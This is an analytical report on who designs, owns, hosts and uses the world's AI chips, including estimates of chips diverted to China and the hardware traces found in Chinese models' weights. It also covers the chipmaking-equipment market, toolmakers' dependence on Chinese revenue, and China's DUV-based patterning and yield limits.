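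Estimates for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 vary more widely, from 200,000 according to the US Commerce Department to about 800,000 according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch prefers the higher number because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail. Epoch converts Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025 into about 710,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.6% of the world total, close to the 4% the Forum's list leaves for everyone else. The Commerce Department's estimate may be lower because it counts only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had obtained many of its processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, from TSMC in Taiwan, so some chips counted as Chinese by designer contain Taiwanese silicon. Estimating how many chips Huawei can make without foreign suppliers requires evidence from factories.

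Most of Epoch's estimates have a 90% range whose top is about twice its bottom. This uncertainty matters little for the conclusion that American companies design nearly all the world's AI chips. Even if Huawei had sold twice as many chips as Epoch estimates, its share would be about 7%.

### Who owns them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the same sales among the largest buyers. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers as a group, usually about half. Epoch AI splits that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the results against what Microsoft and Meta spend on buildings and equipment. It concludes that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle together own around 60% of the computing power Nvidia has sold.

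Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Its own TPUs account for 18% of the total, according to the Forum's figures. Google also buys about 9% of Nvidia's chips, which adds another 6 percentage points. Those 6 points count toward Nvidia's share when compute is broken down by designer, so Google's share is larger as an owner than as a designer.

Epoch's figures imply that the big American buyers it can name own about three-quarters of the world's AI compute. These are the five large companies, Elon Musk's xAI, and CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips. Most of the rest belongs to smaller American cloud companies and foreign firms, which are harder to identify. Many of the foreign firms are taking part in government-backed projects to build national AI capacity. Nvidia earned about 15% of its data-centre revenue from such projects in 2025 and said the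 main customers were based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. American companies therefore own much less than 96% of the world's AI chips, though the exact share is unknown.

Chinese companies own about 5.5% of the world total, counting only chips they made or imported legally. Epoch estimates that they have legally bought 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia since 2022, and it assumes that Chinese customers bought all of Huawei's output. Together, these chips come to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Chips from AMD and from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, would add less than half a percentage point.

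Chinese companies designed nearly two-thirds of the compute in China's recorded stock, even though they design about 4% of the world's. Nvidia's share is much smaller in China's stock than in the world's, but a supplier's share of purchases, a common measure of dependence, is misleading after a ban. Chinese companies own few Nvidia chips largely because the United States stopped selling them the good ones. How much the ban hurts them depends on what they would buy if they were free to choose. China's recorded stock also looks more independent than it is because Huawei's chips contain Taiwanese dies.

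Corrections can also change ownership figures. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents, 5% of the world total, after discovering that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error was almost as large as China's recorded stock. It didn't affect the estimate of how many chips Chinese companies owned, but it slightly understated their share of the total.

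Epoch assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so its ownership shares do not show who uses the chips. As of early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, owned very little of the compute they used. Chinese companies that rented Nvidia chips abroad likewise do not appear as owners, even if they had exclusive use of them.

### Where they are

Counting chips by location requires information about individual data centres. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, built a dataset of 500 AI computing clusters that operated between 2019 and 2025. They found that about 75% of the clusters' computing performance was in the United States and 15% was in China.

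The sample is small, however. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a web version of the study, puts the sample's coverage at 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Companies and countries also report their clusters unevenly. Epoch believed the sample was broadly representative, but it has marked the dataset, now called *GPU Clusters*, as deprecated and directs readers to a newer database of large data centres. That database shows locations more precisely, but it too covers only a minority of the world's AI compute.

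Because so much is missing, the true shares depend largely on the uncounted clusters. Suppose the dataset covers 15% of the world's compute and China hosts 15% of that part. China's true share would be 6.5% if it hosts only 5% of the rest, and about 19% if it hosts 20% of the rest. The dataset can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

The 75% share located in the United States is close to the three-quarters share owned by identifiable American companies, but the similarity is partly chance. Large American companies own data centres abroad, and foreign companies own some in the United States. The location figures also describe the spring of 2025, while the ownership figures run to the end of that year, after American companies had bought millions more chips.

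China's shares of 15% by location and 5.5% by ownership are harder to reconcile. Counting chips that reached China in breach of export controls would narrow the gap, since the 5.5% leaves them out. Changes during 2025 may narrow it further, and an unrepresentative sample in the location estimate could account for the rest. The ownership estimate is the better guide to China's stock at the end of 2025 because it starts from worldwide sales and doesn't depend on which companies publicise their clusters.

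### One chip in five countries

A cloud company based in Singapore might buy an Nvidia chip that TSMC made in Taiwan, install it in a data centre in Malaysia and rent it to an AI developer in China. The chip would count towards the United States' share by designer, Singapore's by owner and Malaysia's by location.

| Question | Country | Where the chip appears |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed it? | United States | In Nvidia's share of sales |
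| Who made it? | Taiwan | In none of these counts |
| Where is it? | Malaysia | In the cluster dataset, if it covers that data centre |
| Who owns it? | Singapore | Among "Other" owners |
| Who uses it? | China | In none of these counts |

All the answers are correct, and each points to a different form of control. The United States and Taiwan can block the original sale, Malaysia can regulate the data centre, and Singapore can regulate the company that owns the chip. The Chinese developer uses the chip's computing power without owning the chip, so it loses access if the cloud company ends the contract. Since November 2026, American rules have required a licence for such arrangements above a certain size, so the chip's user matters as well as its owner.

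Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a study of published AI models, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for the Chinese company ByteDance. At 2.5 H100s each, they are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, which is equal to about 8% of the stock that Chinese companies were recorded as owning at the end of 2025. If a foreign company owns them, a count by owner will not list them under China.

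The lack of data on who uses the chips is probably the most serious gap when judging whether export controls deny compute to their targets. A policy meant to limit the compute available to Chinese developers can look successful in the ownership data while they rent what they need abroad. Rented compute may also help the supplier in bargaining, because a government can threaten to end access long after the chips were delivered.

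### Chips on paper and chips at work

An H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak performance, but chips rarely run at their peak for long. They wait for data from memory or other chips, and the software may not use them efficiently. Unemployment Labs assumed that chips in large training runs achieve about 35% of their rated speed.

The shares would not change if every chip lost the same fraction, but some designs lose more than others. Epoch counts an H200 as one H100 because the two perform about the same number of calculations. The H200 is better for work that depends heavily on memory, because it has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory to the H100's 80, but the unit doesn't reflect this difference.

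The problem is greater for Chinese chips, whose published specifications vary. Figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion calculations per second with 16-bit numbers. Huawei has published no 8-bit figure for the newer 910C, so Epoch assumes the chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Even the right specifications would not show how well the chips work together in large clusters. If Huawei's chips ran at half the percentage of their peak speed that Nvidia's do, Huawei's share of usable compute would be about 1.8%, not 3.6%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Epoch's definition of an H100-equivalent, so its separate count of China's compute has the same limitation.

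Delivered chips may also sit unused until a building or power supply is ready. Epoch generally counts a chip when its seller records the revenue, which can happen when the chip reaches a server manufacturer. Assembling and installing the server can then take weeks or months. In early 2025 CoreWeave needed about three months to get purchased GPUs running, and Epoch estimates that this had fallen to about five weeks by the end of the year.

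The delay matters because the stock grows so fast. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, it grows by about 35% in three months, so a three-month delay would mean that roughly a quarter of all the chips ever delivered were not yet running. A five-week delay would leave about a tenth idle. A country short of electricity or data centres could therefore have a larger share of delivered chips than of working ones. The estimates also leave out unsold inventory, which makes them too low. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

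Epoch also omits some chip designers. Meta and Microsoft have their own AI chips, Intel sells a line called Gaudi, and smaller American companies such as Cerebras make specialised ones. Most of the omitted companies that Epoch discusses are American, but it also leaves out Chinese designers other than Huawei and Cambricon. Epoch thinks that everything it leaves out amounts to less than 10% of the world's AI compute. In the extreme case where the missing chips made up a full 10% and all came from Chinese designers, the American share would fall from 96% to 86%, and the Chinese share would rise almost fourfold, to about 14%.

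Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its count, but the error is probably small because so many of the world's AI chips are new.

### Diverted chips

Export controls give some buyers a reason to hide what they own. Since the end of April 2026, Epoch's ownership data has included chips diverted to China as a separate category. Epoch at first left these chips out, and the introductory page of *AI Chip Owners* still describes them as excluded.

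Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. Most of the diverted compute arrived in 2025.

Adding the middle estimate of diverted chips raises China's share of world ownership from 5.5% to about 9%. The low estimate raises it to 7%, and the high one to between 13% and 14%. The world total stays the same because Nvidia recorded these chips as sold and Epoch had already counted them, mostly under "Other". The shares by designer don't change either, since the chips were already counted as American. American designs account for just over a third of China's recorded compute, but about 60% once the middle estimate of diverted chips is included.

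The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much diversion has gone unnoticed. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though some are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch assumes that between 10% and 80% of all diversion has become public. Its estimate from the allegations has a middle figure of about 530,000, and a separate estimate from reports of sales inside China has one of about 700,000. Epoch combined the two by averaging simulated results, which raised the middle figure because each set of simulations included a few very large totals.

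Other researchers reached similar numbers, but the estimates are not independent. In a 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were diverted to China in 2024, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), a statement from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). An analyst at ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. ChinaTalk's estimate began with the 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch used parts of their model, so an error in Grunewald and Fist's work could affect all three estimates.

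Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, whereas Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* dates the analysis to September 2026 and the suspected trade to between April 2024 and June 2025. The gap does not prove diversion, because two countries' records of the same trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for recording where goods came from. At the value per unit of compute in the largest case Epoch lists, $3 billion would represent about 170,000 H100-equivalents. That is below Epoch's range for all diversion, but it covers only one route, so it neither contradicts the range nor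 shows whether the middle estimate is right.

In November 2026, evidence about which chips Chinese companies had used came from AI models they had published. Unemployment Labs, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, examined the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally set weights to random values before training starts. On Nvidia's chips, the arrangement of these values depends on how many processor cores the chip has. An H100 has 132, and the main versions of Blackwell have 148 or 152. Training alters the values but leaves traces of them, so the researchers could search for the starting values and the type of chip that best fitted those traces.

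The researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. Nobody had reported an American licence to export such chips to China. In all 24 cases where a developer had publicly named its hardware, the method gave the same answer. The matches for the six models were far stronger than chance could plausibly produce, even in a search through about 6 trillion combinations. The newest models the researchers could analyse from several other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, matched the older Hopper generation.

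The study is good evidence that these four companies had access to Blackwells, but it reveals little about how many chips entered China. It identifies the hardware that set the starting values, and a developer could in principle have trained the model on other hardware. It also doesn't show where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone broke the rules. A company that rented Blackwells in another country would leave the same traces as one that had them in Beijing.

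The researchers estimated that the training runs needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwells each. If every run used different chips, the best estimates add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 Blackwells, or at most about 23,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 4% of Epoch's middle estimate for diverted chips. A total this small is consistent with either very little diversion or a great deal.

### How quickly the shares can change

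Most of the world's AI compute is very new. If the stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, the chips that existed at the start make up 1/3.3, or about 30%, of the total at the end, and the other 70% is less than a year old. For any annual growth factor g, the new share is 1 − 1/g, so if the stock doubles in a year, half of it is new at the end of the year.

Epoch's totals are consistent with fast growth, but they are too rounded to confirm the 70%. Epoch estimates that designers sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, out of about 20 million ever sold, so at least half the stock was then less than a year old. It also estimates that Nvidia sold almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If sales across the whole market kept tripling every year, two-thirds of the stock would always be less than a year old.

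Published shares go out of date quickly because the total stock of AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, only about a third of the compute that existed in early December 2026 was already there at the end of 2025, when the 96% share and the ownership figures were measured. About an eighth existed in March 2025, the date of the location data.

For the same reason, a refusal to sell new chips takes effect quickly. Suppose China starts the year with 5.5% of the world's compute. If it gets no new chips, its share falls to 1.7% by the end of the year, even if it keeps every chip it has. If it instead gets 15% of the year's new compute, through licensed purchases or its own production, its share rises to about 12%. A decision about one year's deliveries can therefore affect China's share more than all its earlier purchases. To hold its share at 5.5%, China would need about 2.5 million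 more H100-equivalents within the year, nearly five times what Epoch estimates Huawei supplied in 2025.

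## Company accounts and trade statistics: who supplies chipmaking equipment

China can make more of its own AI chips only if its foundries have enough chipmaking machines, most of which still come from foreign companies. The largest suppliers are the Big Five toolmakers. Published estimates of their combined market share range from 56–66% to 70–75%, mainly because they cover different kinds of equipment. Even the higher estimate understates the share of the market that the American, Dutch and Japanese governments can control through export licenses.

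### What goes into the Big Five's share

The higher estimate comes from The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*, an unsigned web book and not a strong source. The book covers only wafer fab equipment, the machines that process wafers, and cites an industry forecast of $115.7 billion for that market in 2025. The lower estimate, from the market research firm MarketsandMarkets' *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Companies*, also covers machines that test, cut and package chips. It puts this broader market at $166 billion, so its lower percentage implies higher sales for the five companies.

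| Basis of the share | Big Five sales | Market | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Machine Behind AI, wafer fab equipment | $81–87 billion (implied) | $116 billion | 70–75% |
| MarketsandMarkets, all chipmaking equipment | $93–110 billion (implied) | $166 billion | 56–66% |
| Full company revenue, divided by the industry association's total | $112 billion | $135 billion | 83% |

In their most recent financial years, ASML had revenue of €32.7 billion (about $37 billion), Applied Materials $28.4 billion, Lam Research $18.4 billion, Tokyo Electron ¥2.44 trillion (about $16 billion) and KLA $12.2 billion. The last row divides their combined revenue by the world total from SEMI (2026), the equipment makers' association. The result, 83%, overstates their share because toolmakers' revenue includes servicing, spare parts and upgrades, while market totals mainly count new equipment.

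*Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a survey of the chip industry, reproduces a ranking by the research firm TrendForce in which the ten largest toolmakers had revenue of $35.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. SEMI (2025) put sales by all toolmakers in that quarter at $33.7 billion. Ten companies can't sell more than the whole industry, so the company figures must include revenue that SEMI's total leaves out.

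TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* gives ASML's revenue as $27.5 billion. Another research firm, CINNO, gives about $37.2 billion, which matches the total in ASML's accounts. TechInsights does not explain what its figure covers, but the difference of almost $10 billion is most likely service and upgrades. ASML's share of the $136 billion market that TechInsights reports is 20% if only its machines are counted and 27% if all its revenue is.

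Applied Materials earned $20.8 billion of its $28.4 billion in revenue from the division that sells chipmaking machines. Most of the rest came from services, and a little from display-making equipment. Excluding the non-machine revenue of ASML and Applied alone lowers the Big Five's sales from $112 billion to about $95 billion, or 70% of SEMI's total. The other three companies also have service businesses, so the five companies' true share of new equipment sales is somewhat lower. This helps reconcile the two published estimates. If the five sold $81–87 billion of wafer fab equipment, they had 70–75% of that market and 60–64% of SEMI's broader one.

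SEMI's total also includes test and packaging equipment, where other companies lead. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Global semiconductor equipment billings reached $135 billion in 2025*, sales of test equipment rose by 55% in 2025 as AI chips became harder to test. Such growth lowers the Big Five's share of total equipment sales even if they lose no customers to competitors.

Differences between the companies' financial years add a smaller error. Lam's and KLA's ended in June 2025, Applied's in October, ASML's in December and Tokyo Electron's in March 2026, so the $112 billion combines sales from across 21 months. Lam's revenue over a later twelve months was about $20.6 billion, 12% more than in its financial year. Exchange rates also affect the shares, because ASML reports in euros and Tokyo Electron in yen. A stronger euro raises ASML's share in dollars even if it sells no more scanners.

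### The $41.4 billion market and China's 6.5%

The Chinese market for chipmaking equipment was probably worth about $41.4 billion in 2025. *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions*, by the equipment analyst Castellano, gives that figure as the size of the world market and puts Chinese toolmakers' share of it at 6.5%. But the Big Five alone earned nearly three times as much. Castellano also puts the Big Five's sales in China at $26.8 billion and their share of the Chinese market at 65%, which implies a Chinese market of about $41 billion.

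The 6.5%, however, looks like a share of the world market. If it were a share of $41.4 billion, all the Chinese toolmakers together would have sold only $2.7 billion of equipment. Naura, the largest of them, had that much revenue in the second and third quarters of 2025 alone, according to TrendForce's ranking. A 6.5% share of the world's wafer fab equipment would be about $7.5 billion. Naura, AMEC, ACM Research and Piotech probably had combined revenue of $8 billion to $9 billion in 2025, judging by full-year results for two of them and nine-month results for the other two. Some of that revenue came from services, so 6.5% is about right.

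Castellano puts the Chinese share at only 1.2% in 2021 and 5.6% in 2024. The Chinese companies' revenue grew by 30.5% in 2025, compared with an average of 9.3% for the leading foreign companies. Castellano counts ACM Research as Chinese, which is debatable because the company has its headquarters in the United States but does most of its business through a subsidiary in Shanghai.

### The 89% that isn't quite value added

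The United States (41%), Europe (24%) and Japan (24%) created 89% of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to the American Action Forum. It cites the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies.

Value added normally means the value of what a producer makes minus the cost of what it buys in, such as materials, energy and services. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) uses this definition for official American statistics. Market share is instead based on the seller's whole price. ASML, a Dutch company, sells a standard EUV scanner for about €180 million, but buys the mirrors from Zeiss and the high-power laser from Trumpf, both German companies. If ASML spent €100 million of the price on parts from other firms, the full €180 million would still count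 towards the Netherlands' market share, but ASML's value added would be €80 million, and much of the rest would belong to Germany.

The Association's figure probably doesn't measure value added in this sense. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a Boston Consulting Group report for the Association, gave an earlier version of the figure, for 2022. According to its notes, which *Taiwan at the Core* reprints, the report divided equipment among countries by company revenue and headquarters location. If the 2024 figures follow the same method, the 89% is close to a market share by the seller's nationality. It would then miss Zeiss's and Trumpf's contribution to a Dutch scanner, which a measure of value added would capture.

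Sales figures support this reading. Among the 20 largest toolmakers of 2024, American companies had 43% of sales, Japanese companies 27% and Dutch companies 26%. Each figure is slightly higher than the Association's, as expected, because the list leaves out hundreds of smaller firms. The 2022 version gave the United States 47%, Japan 25% and the European Union 18%. If the two versions are comparable, the joint share rose from 90% to at least 96% in two years, with Europe gaining at least 8 percentage points and the United States losing 4.

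### Concentration by firm and by government

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the suppliers' squared shares, varies widely depending on who counts as a single supplier. The shares used here come from the 2024 sales of the 20 largest toolmakers. *Taiwan at the Core* lists Japan's total as 20.8%, but the ten Japanese companies in its table add up to 26.9%, so the calculation uses the corrected total.

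| Who decides whether to sell | Index | Equally concentrated market |
|---|---|---|
| Each company | 0.14 | About seven equal suppliers |
| Each government, for companies based in its country | 0.33 | About three equal suppliers |
| The United States, the Netherlands and Japan acting as one | 0.92 | Almost a single supplier |

All three index values are too high because they leave out smaller companies. If those companies had 10% of the world market, the values would fall to about 0.11, 0.26 and 0.75. Their order would stay the same, and the increase from separate governments to a coalition would still be large. No American company has much more than a fifth of sales, but one government licenses exports by all five American companies on the list.

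American, Dutch and Japanese companies together had 96% of the top 20's sales, compared with 76% for the Big Five alone. The difference includes Screen and Advantest of Japan and ASM International, a second large Dutch toolmaker. In the price formula of Clayton and colleagues, with an elasticity of substitution of 3, a withdrawal by suppliers with 76% of the market doubles the buyer's effective price, while a withdrawal by those with 96% multiplies it by almost five. Judging the coalition's power by the Big Five's share therefore underestimates it, provided that the three governments act together.

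### What the average hides

These indexes treat the industry as one market, but each type of equipment is a separate market, and only one company sells EUV scanners.

| Equipment | Leading foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (100%) | None |
| DUV lithography | ASML (about 90%), Nikon, Canon | SMEE |
| Coating and developing the light-sensitive layer | Tokyo Electron (91%), Screen | Kingsemi |
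| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Naura, Piotech |
| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | ACM Research |
| Polishing the wafer flat | Applied Materials, Ebara | Hwatsing |

The lithography shares come from Castellano, and Tokyo Electron's 91% comes from The Machine Behind AI. The index for EUV scanners is 1, whether calculated by company or by government. The index for DUV scanners is at least 0.81. ASML's two established DUV competitors are both Japanese, so the Netherlands and Japan together license almost the entire supply.

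Japan's position is stronger than its 27% share of sales suggests. Another machine must coat each wafer with a light-sensitive layer before a scanner prints on it, then develop the pattern after exposure. Tokyo Electron has nine-tenths of the market for these machines by value, and its main rival outside China, Screen, is also Japanese. China's Kingsemi makes them too, so if its machines were good enough, a Japanese refusal to sell to China would do less harm than the market share implies.

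According to Castellano, Chinese companies have made the most progress in heating, sputtering, polishing and cleaning equipment, and their next opportunities are in etching and deposition. A Chinese supplier's inclusion in the table doesn't show that its machines can replace foreign ones in an advanced fab; that requires evidence from the factories.

Spending is a poor guide to which machines matter most, and the spending figures are unreliable. *The Machine Behind AI* assigns about 36% of spending on wafer fab equipment to lithography and 25% to deposition. But 36% of the $115.7 billion total is about $42 billion, more than ASML's total revenue, including service. ASML's machine sales plus a few billion dollars for its rivals suggest that lithography's share is about a quarter. Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, describes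 deposition, not lithography, as the largest equipment market. He also found that Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron lost share in the markets they serve in 2025, while ASML, Lam and KLA gained.

Castellano's earlier article estimates that a fab making 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres without EUV needs roughly 20 immersion DUV scanners, 350 etching machines and 175 machines for chemical vapour deposition, a common way of laying down films. Scanners make up less than 4% of these machines, but they are the only ones that can print a circuit pattern. If the Netherlands and Japan refused to sell the scanners, the fab would have little reason to buy the other machines, and American companies would lose sales of etching and deposition tools that Washington had never restricted.

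### American machines from Malaysia and Singapore

All these shares assign a machine to the country where its seller is headquartered. Customs officers record where the machine comes from, which gives such different results that someone relying on trade statistics alone would think American toolmakers had almost left China.

China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by 34% in 2025 to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Yet Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned almost $19 billion from Chinese customers in their 2025 financial years, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*, which draws on an analysis by Nikkei Asia.

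A large part of the difference comes from factories in Southeast Asia. Lam's largest plant is in Penang, Malaysia, and Applied and KLA have been expanding in Singapore. Chinese customs recorded $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore in 2025, up 17%, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than double the 2024 figure. index.vn cites Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, who attributes the rise largely to American companies expanding production in the region. In his view, they are building machines there, not just shipping American-made ones through it.

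Southeast Asia cannot explain the whole gap, however. Even if every machine from Singapore and Malaysia had been American, the three routes would account for about $11 billion, almost $8 billion less than the companies' Chinese revenue. Customs figures for machines exclude service fees and may exclude spare parts, which can appear under other headings. Applied also has factories in Germany, Israel, Italy, South Korea and Taiwan. The customs figures cover the calendar year 2025, while much of the companies' revenue dates from 2024.

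The place of production affects which governments can stop a sale. If Lam builds a machine in Penang, Malaysia could hold it at port, but Washington can still require a licence under the foreign direct product rule. For American firms, headquarters are therefore a better guide to Washington's leverage than shipping records. Production in the United States gives Washington additional leverage over ASML, whose laser-making subsidiary, Cymer, is in San Diego.

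Sales by region, another common set of statistics, record where the buyers are but not who supplied them. SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association, reports that fabs in China bought $49.3 billion of equipment in 2025, which made China the world's largest customer with 37% of purchases. Fabs in North America bought $10.9 billion.

### What the toolmakers earn in China

China buys more than a third of the world's chipmaking equipment, and the five largest toolmakers all depend heavily on those sales. This gives China some power over its suppliers.

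| Company | Period | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | 2025 | About $10.8 billion | 29% |
| Applied Materials | Year to October 2025 | $8.5 billion | 30%, down from 37% |
| Lam Research | Year to June 2025 | $6.2 billion | 34%, down from 42% |
| Tokyo Electron | Year to March 2025 | At least about $6 billion | More than 40% |
| KLA | Year to June 2025 | $4.0 billion | 33%, down from 43% |

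The shares and the American companies' revenues come from Tom's Hardware. The figures for ASML and Tokyo Electron are estimates based on each company's total revenue and its reported China share. The five companies together earned about $36 billion in China, far more than Castellano's $26.8 billion. Part of the difference comes from ASML, for which Castellano calculates $8.1 billion by taking 29.4% of $27.6 billion. This seems to apply China's share of all ASML's revenue to its machine sales alone.

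ASML's figures also allow a rough estimate of its service revenue from China. China accounted for 33% of ASML's machine sales in 2025 but only 29% of its total revenue. If TechInsights' $27.5 billion covers just machines, Chinese customers bought about $9.1 billion of them and spent about $1.7 billion on service and upgrades. Ending servicing would therefore cost ASML less than a fifth as much as ending new sales, though it could put China's installed scanners at risk. The Dutch side could threaten to end servicing at relatively low cost, as long as Chinese customers don't respond by cancelling their orders for new machines.

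Lam's Chinese revenue was almost the same in its 2025 financial year as the year before. China's share of its revenue dropped by eight percentage points because total revenue grew by 24%. But Applied's Chinese revenue fell by about 15%. Its finance chief, Brice Hill, told analysts that American restrictions had cumulatively closed off the equivalent of about 10% of the Chinese market in the 2024 financial year and more than twice that in 2025.

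The toolmakers expected their dependence on China to decline further. In January 2026, ASML forecast revenue of €36–40 billion for the year, with around 20% from China. That implies sales to China of €7–8 billion, down from about €9.5 billion in 2025. Tokyo Electron's finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, expected China's share of revenue to fall to around 35% in the year to March 2026 and was unsure whether it would drop below 30% the year after.

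Losing the Chinese market would seriously hurt all five companies, though not equally. Tokyo Electron has the largest share of revenue at stake, so Japan has a stronger commercial reason to resist tighter controls than is apparent from the totals alone. An important risk for the American companies is that lower sales could also mean less research. China could punish a toolmaker by buying from a rival only if that toolmaker has one, so it has more bargaining power over suppliers of cleaning and etching tools than over ASML.

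Demand from other countries has made the toolmakers less dependent on sales to China. Equipment purchases in China were flat in 2025, at just over $49 billion, while those in the rest of the world grew by 27% and Taiwan's almost doubled. China's share of world purchases fell from 42% in 2024 to 37% in 2025, and then to 30% in the first quarter of 2026. A Chinese boycott would have cost the industry a much smaller part of its sales in early 2026 than two years before, but that advantage could disappear if spending on AI fabs elsewhere slowed.

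## Factory and technical evidence: how far China can replace foreign suppliers

China already has enough foreign lithography scanners to print far more Ascend processors than Huawei can finish with the high-bandwidth memory it can get. Chinese toolmakers now sell many of the other machines a fab needs, but none has yet shown that its immersion scanners work in mass production.

### Fine lines without EUV

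The smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure has a width of

k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the manufacturing process. SemiAnalysis gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k₁. With the 193-nanometre light of immersion DUV machines and an NA of 1.35, the limit is about 36 nanometres. ASML's NXT:1980i, the most common immersion scanner in China, achieves 38. Lines of that width, with equal gaps between them, repeat every 76 nanometres. The finest metal lines in TSMC's 5-nanometre generation repeat every 28. (The names of chip generations are labels and no longer match any dimension on the chip.)

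Chipmakers get around the limit with self-aligned quadruple patterning. They print widely spaced lines, cover them with a thin film and etch the film away except on the sides of the lines. They then remove the original lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each. Repeating the process on the walls produces four lines for every one printed and reduces the spacing from 76 nanometres to 19. TSMC and SMIC both made 7-nanometre chips this way, according to SemiAnalysis, which thinks even the 28-nanometre spacing is possible without EUV.

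The walls form only parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them into a circuit, and each cut must land in the right place. Two NXT:1980i machines working on the same wafer can be misaligned by 2.5 nanometres, almost a fifth of the width of a line in a 28-nanometre pattern. Every extra step also takes up time on deposition, etching and cleaning machines and can introduce defects. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026. TSMC needs about three months for chips of a similar generation.

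Industry insiders put the yield of this method at about 40%, against the usual 80%, according to a Hindustan Times article from early December 2026. The article doesn't name them or give the size of the chip, which matters a great deal. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the yield is

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. For chips of the same size, a yield of 40% instead of 80% means about four times as many defects. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, each with an area of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work.

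The formula helps explain why Huawei changed its design. The Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. With the defect density from Epoch's example, 18% of the larger dies would work and 35% of the smaller ones. A standard wafer has room for about 80 large dies or 143 small ones, so it would supply enough working dies for seven 910Cs or twenty-five 950s. Each 950 is weaker than a 910C, with about half the computing power of an H100, but the smaller dies still more than double the compute SMIC gets from a wafer. The 35% is close to the insiders' 40%, but this doesn't confirm their figure because the 70% is only an assumption.

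SMIC may have little room left to improve. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, believes Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits further with their current tools. Epoch AI expects one more step, to a process about 20% denser, in time for Huawei's 2028 chip. Either way, Huawei must get most of its future gains from larger packages and stacking dies.

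### Three hundred and forty scanners

The most detailed count of China's scanners comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington group that favours banning scanner sales to China. CTS estimates that Chinese chipmakers bought 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*. About 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 28 were more capable models and the rest were older. The count excludes foreign-owned fabs in China. The Hindustan Times article gives "at least 340" without naming a source, but the figure probably comes from the same estimate.

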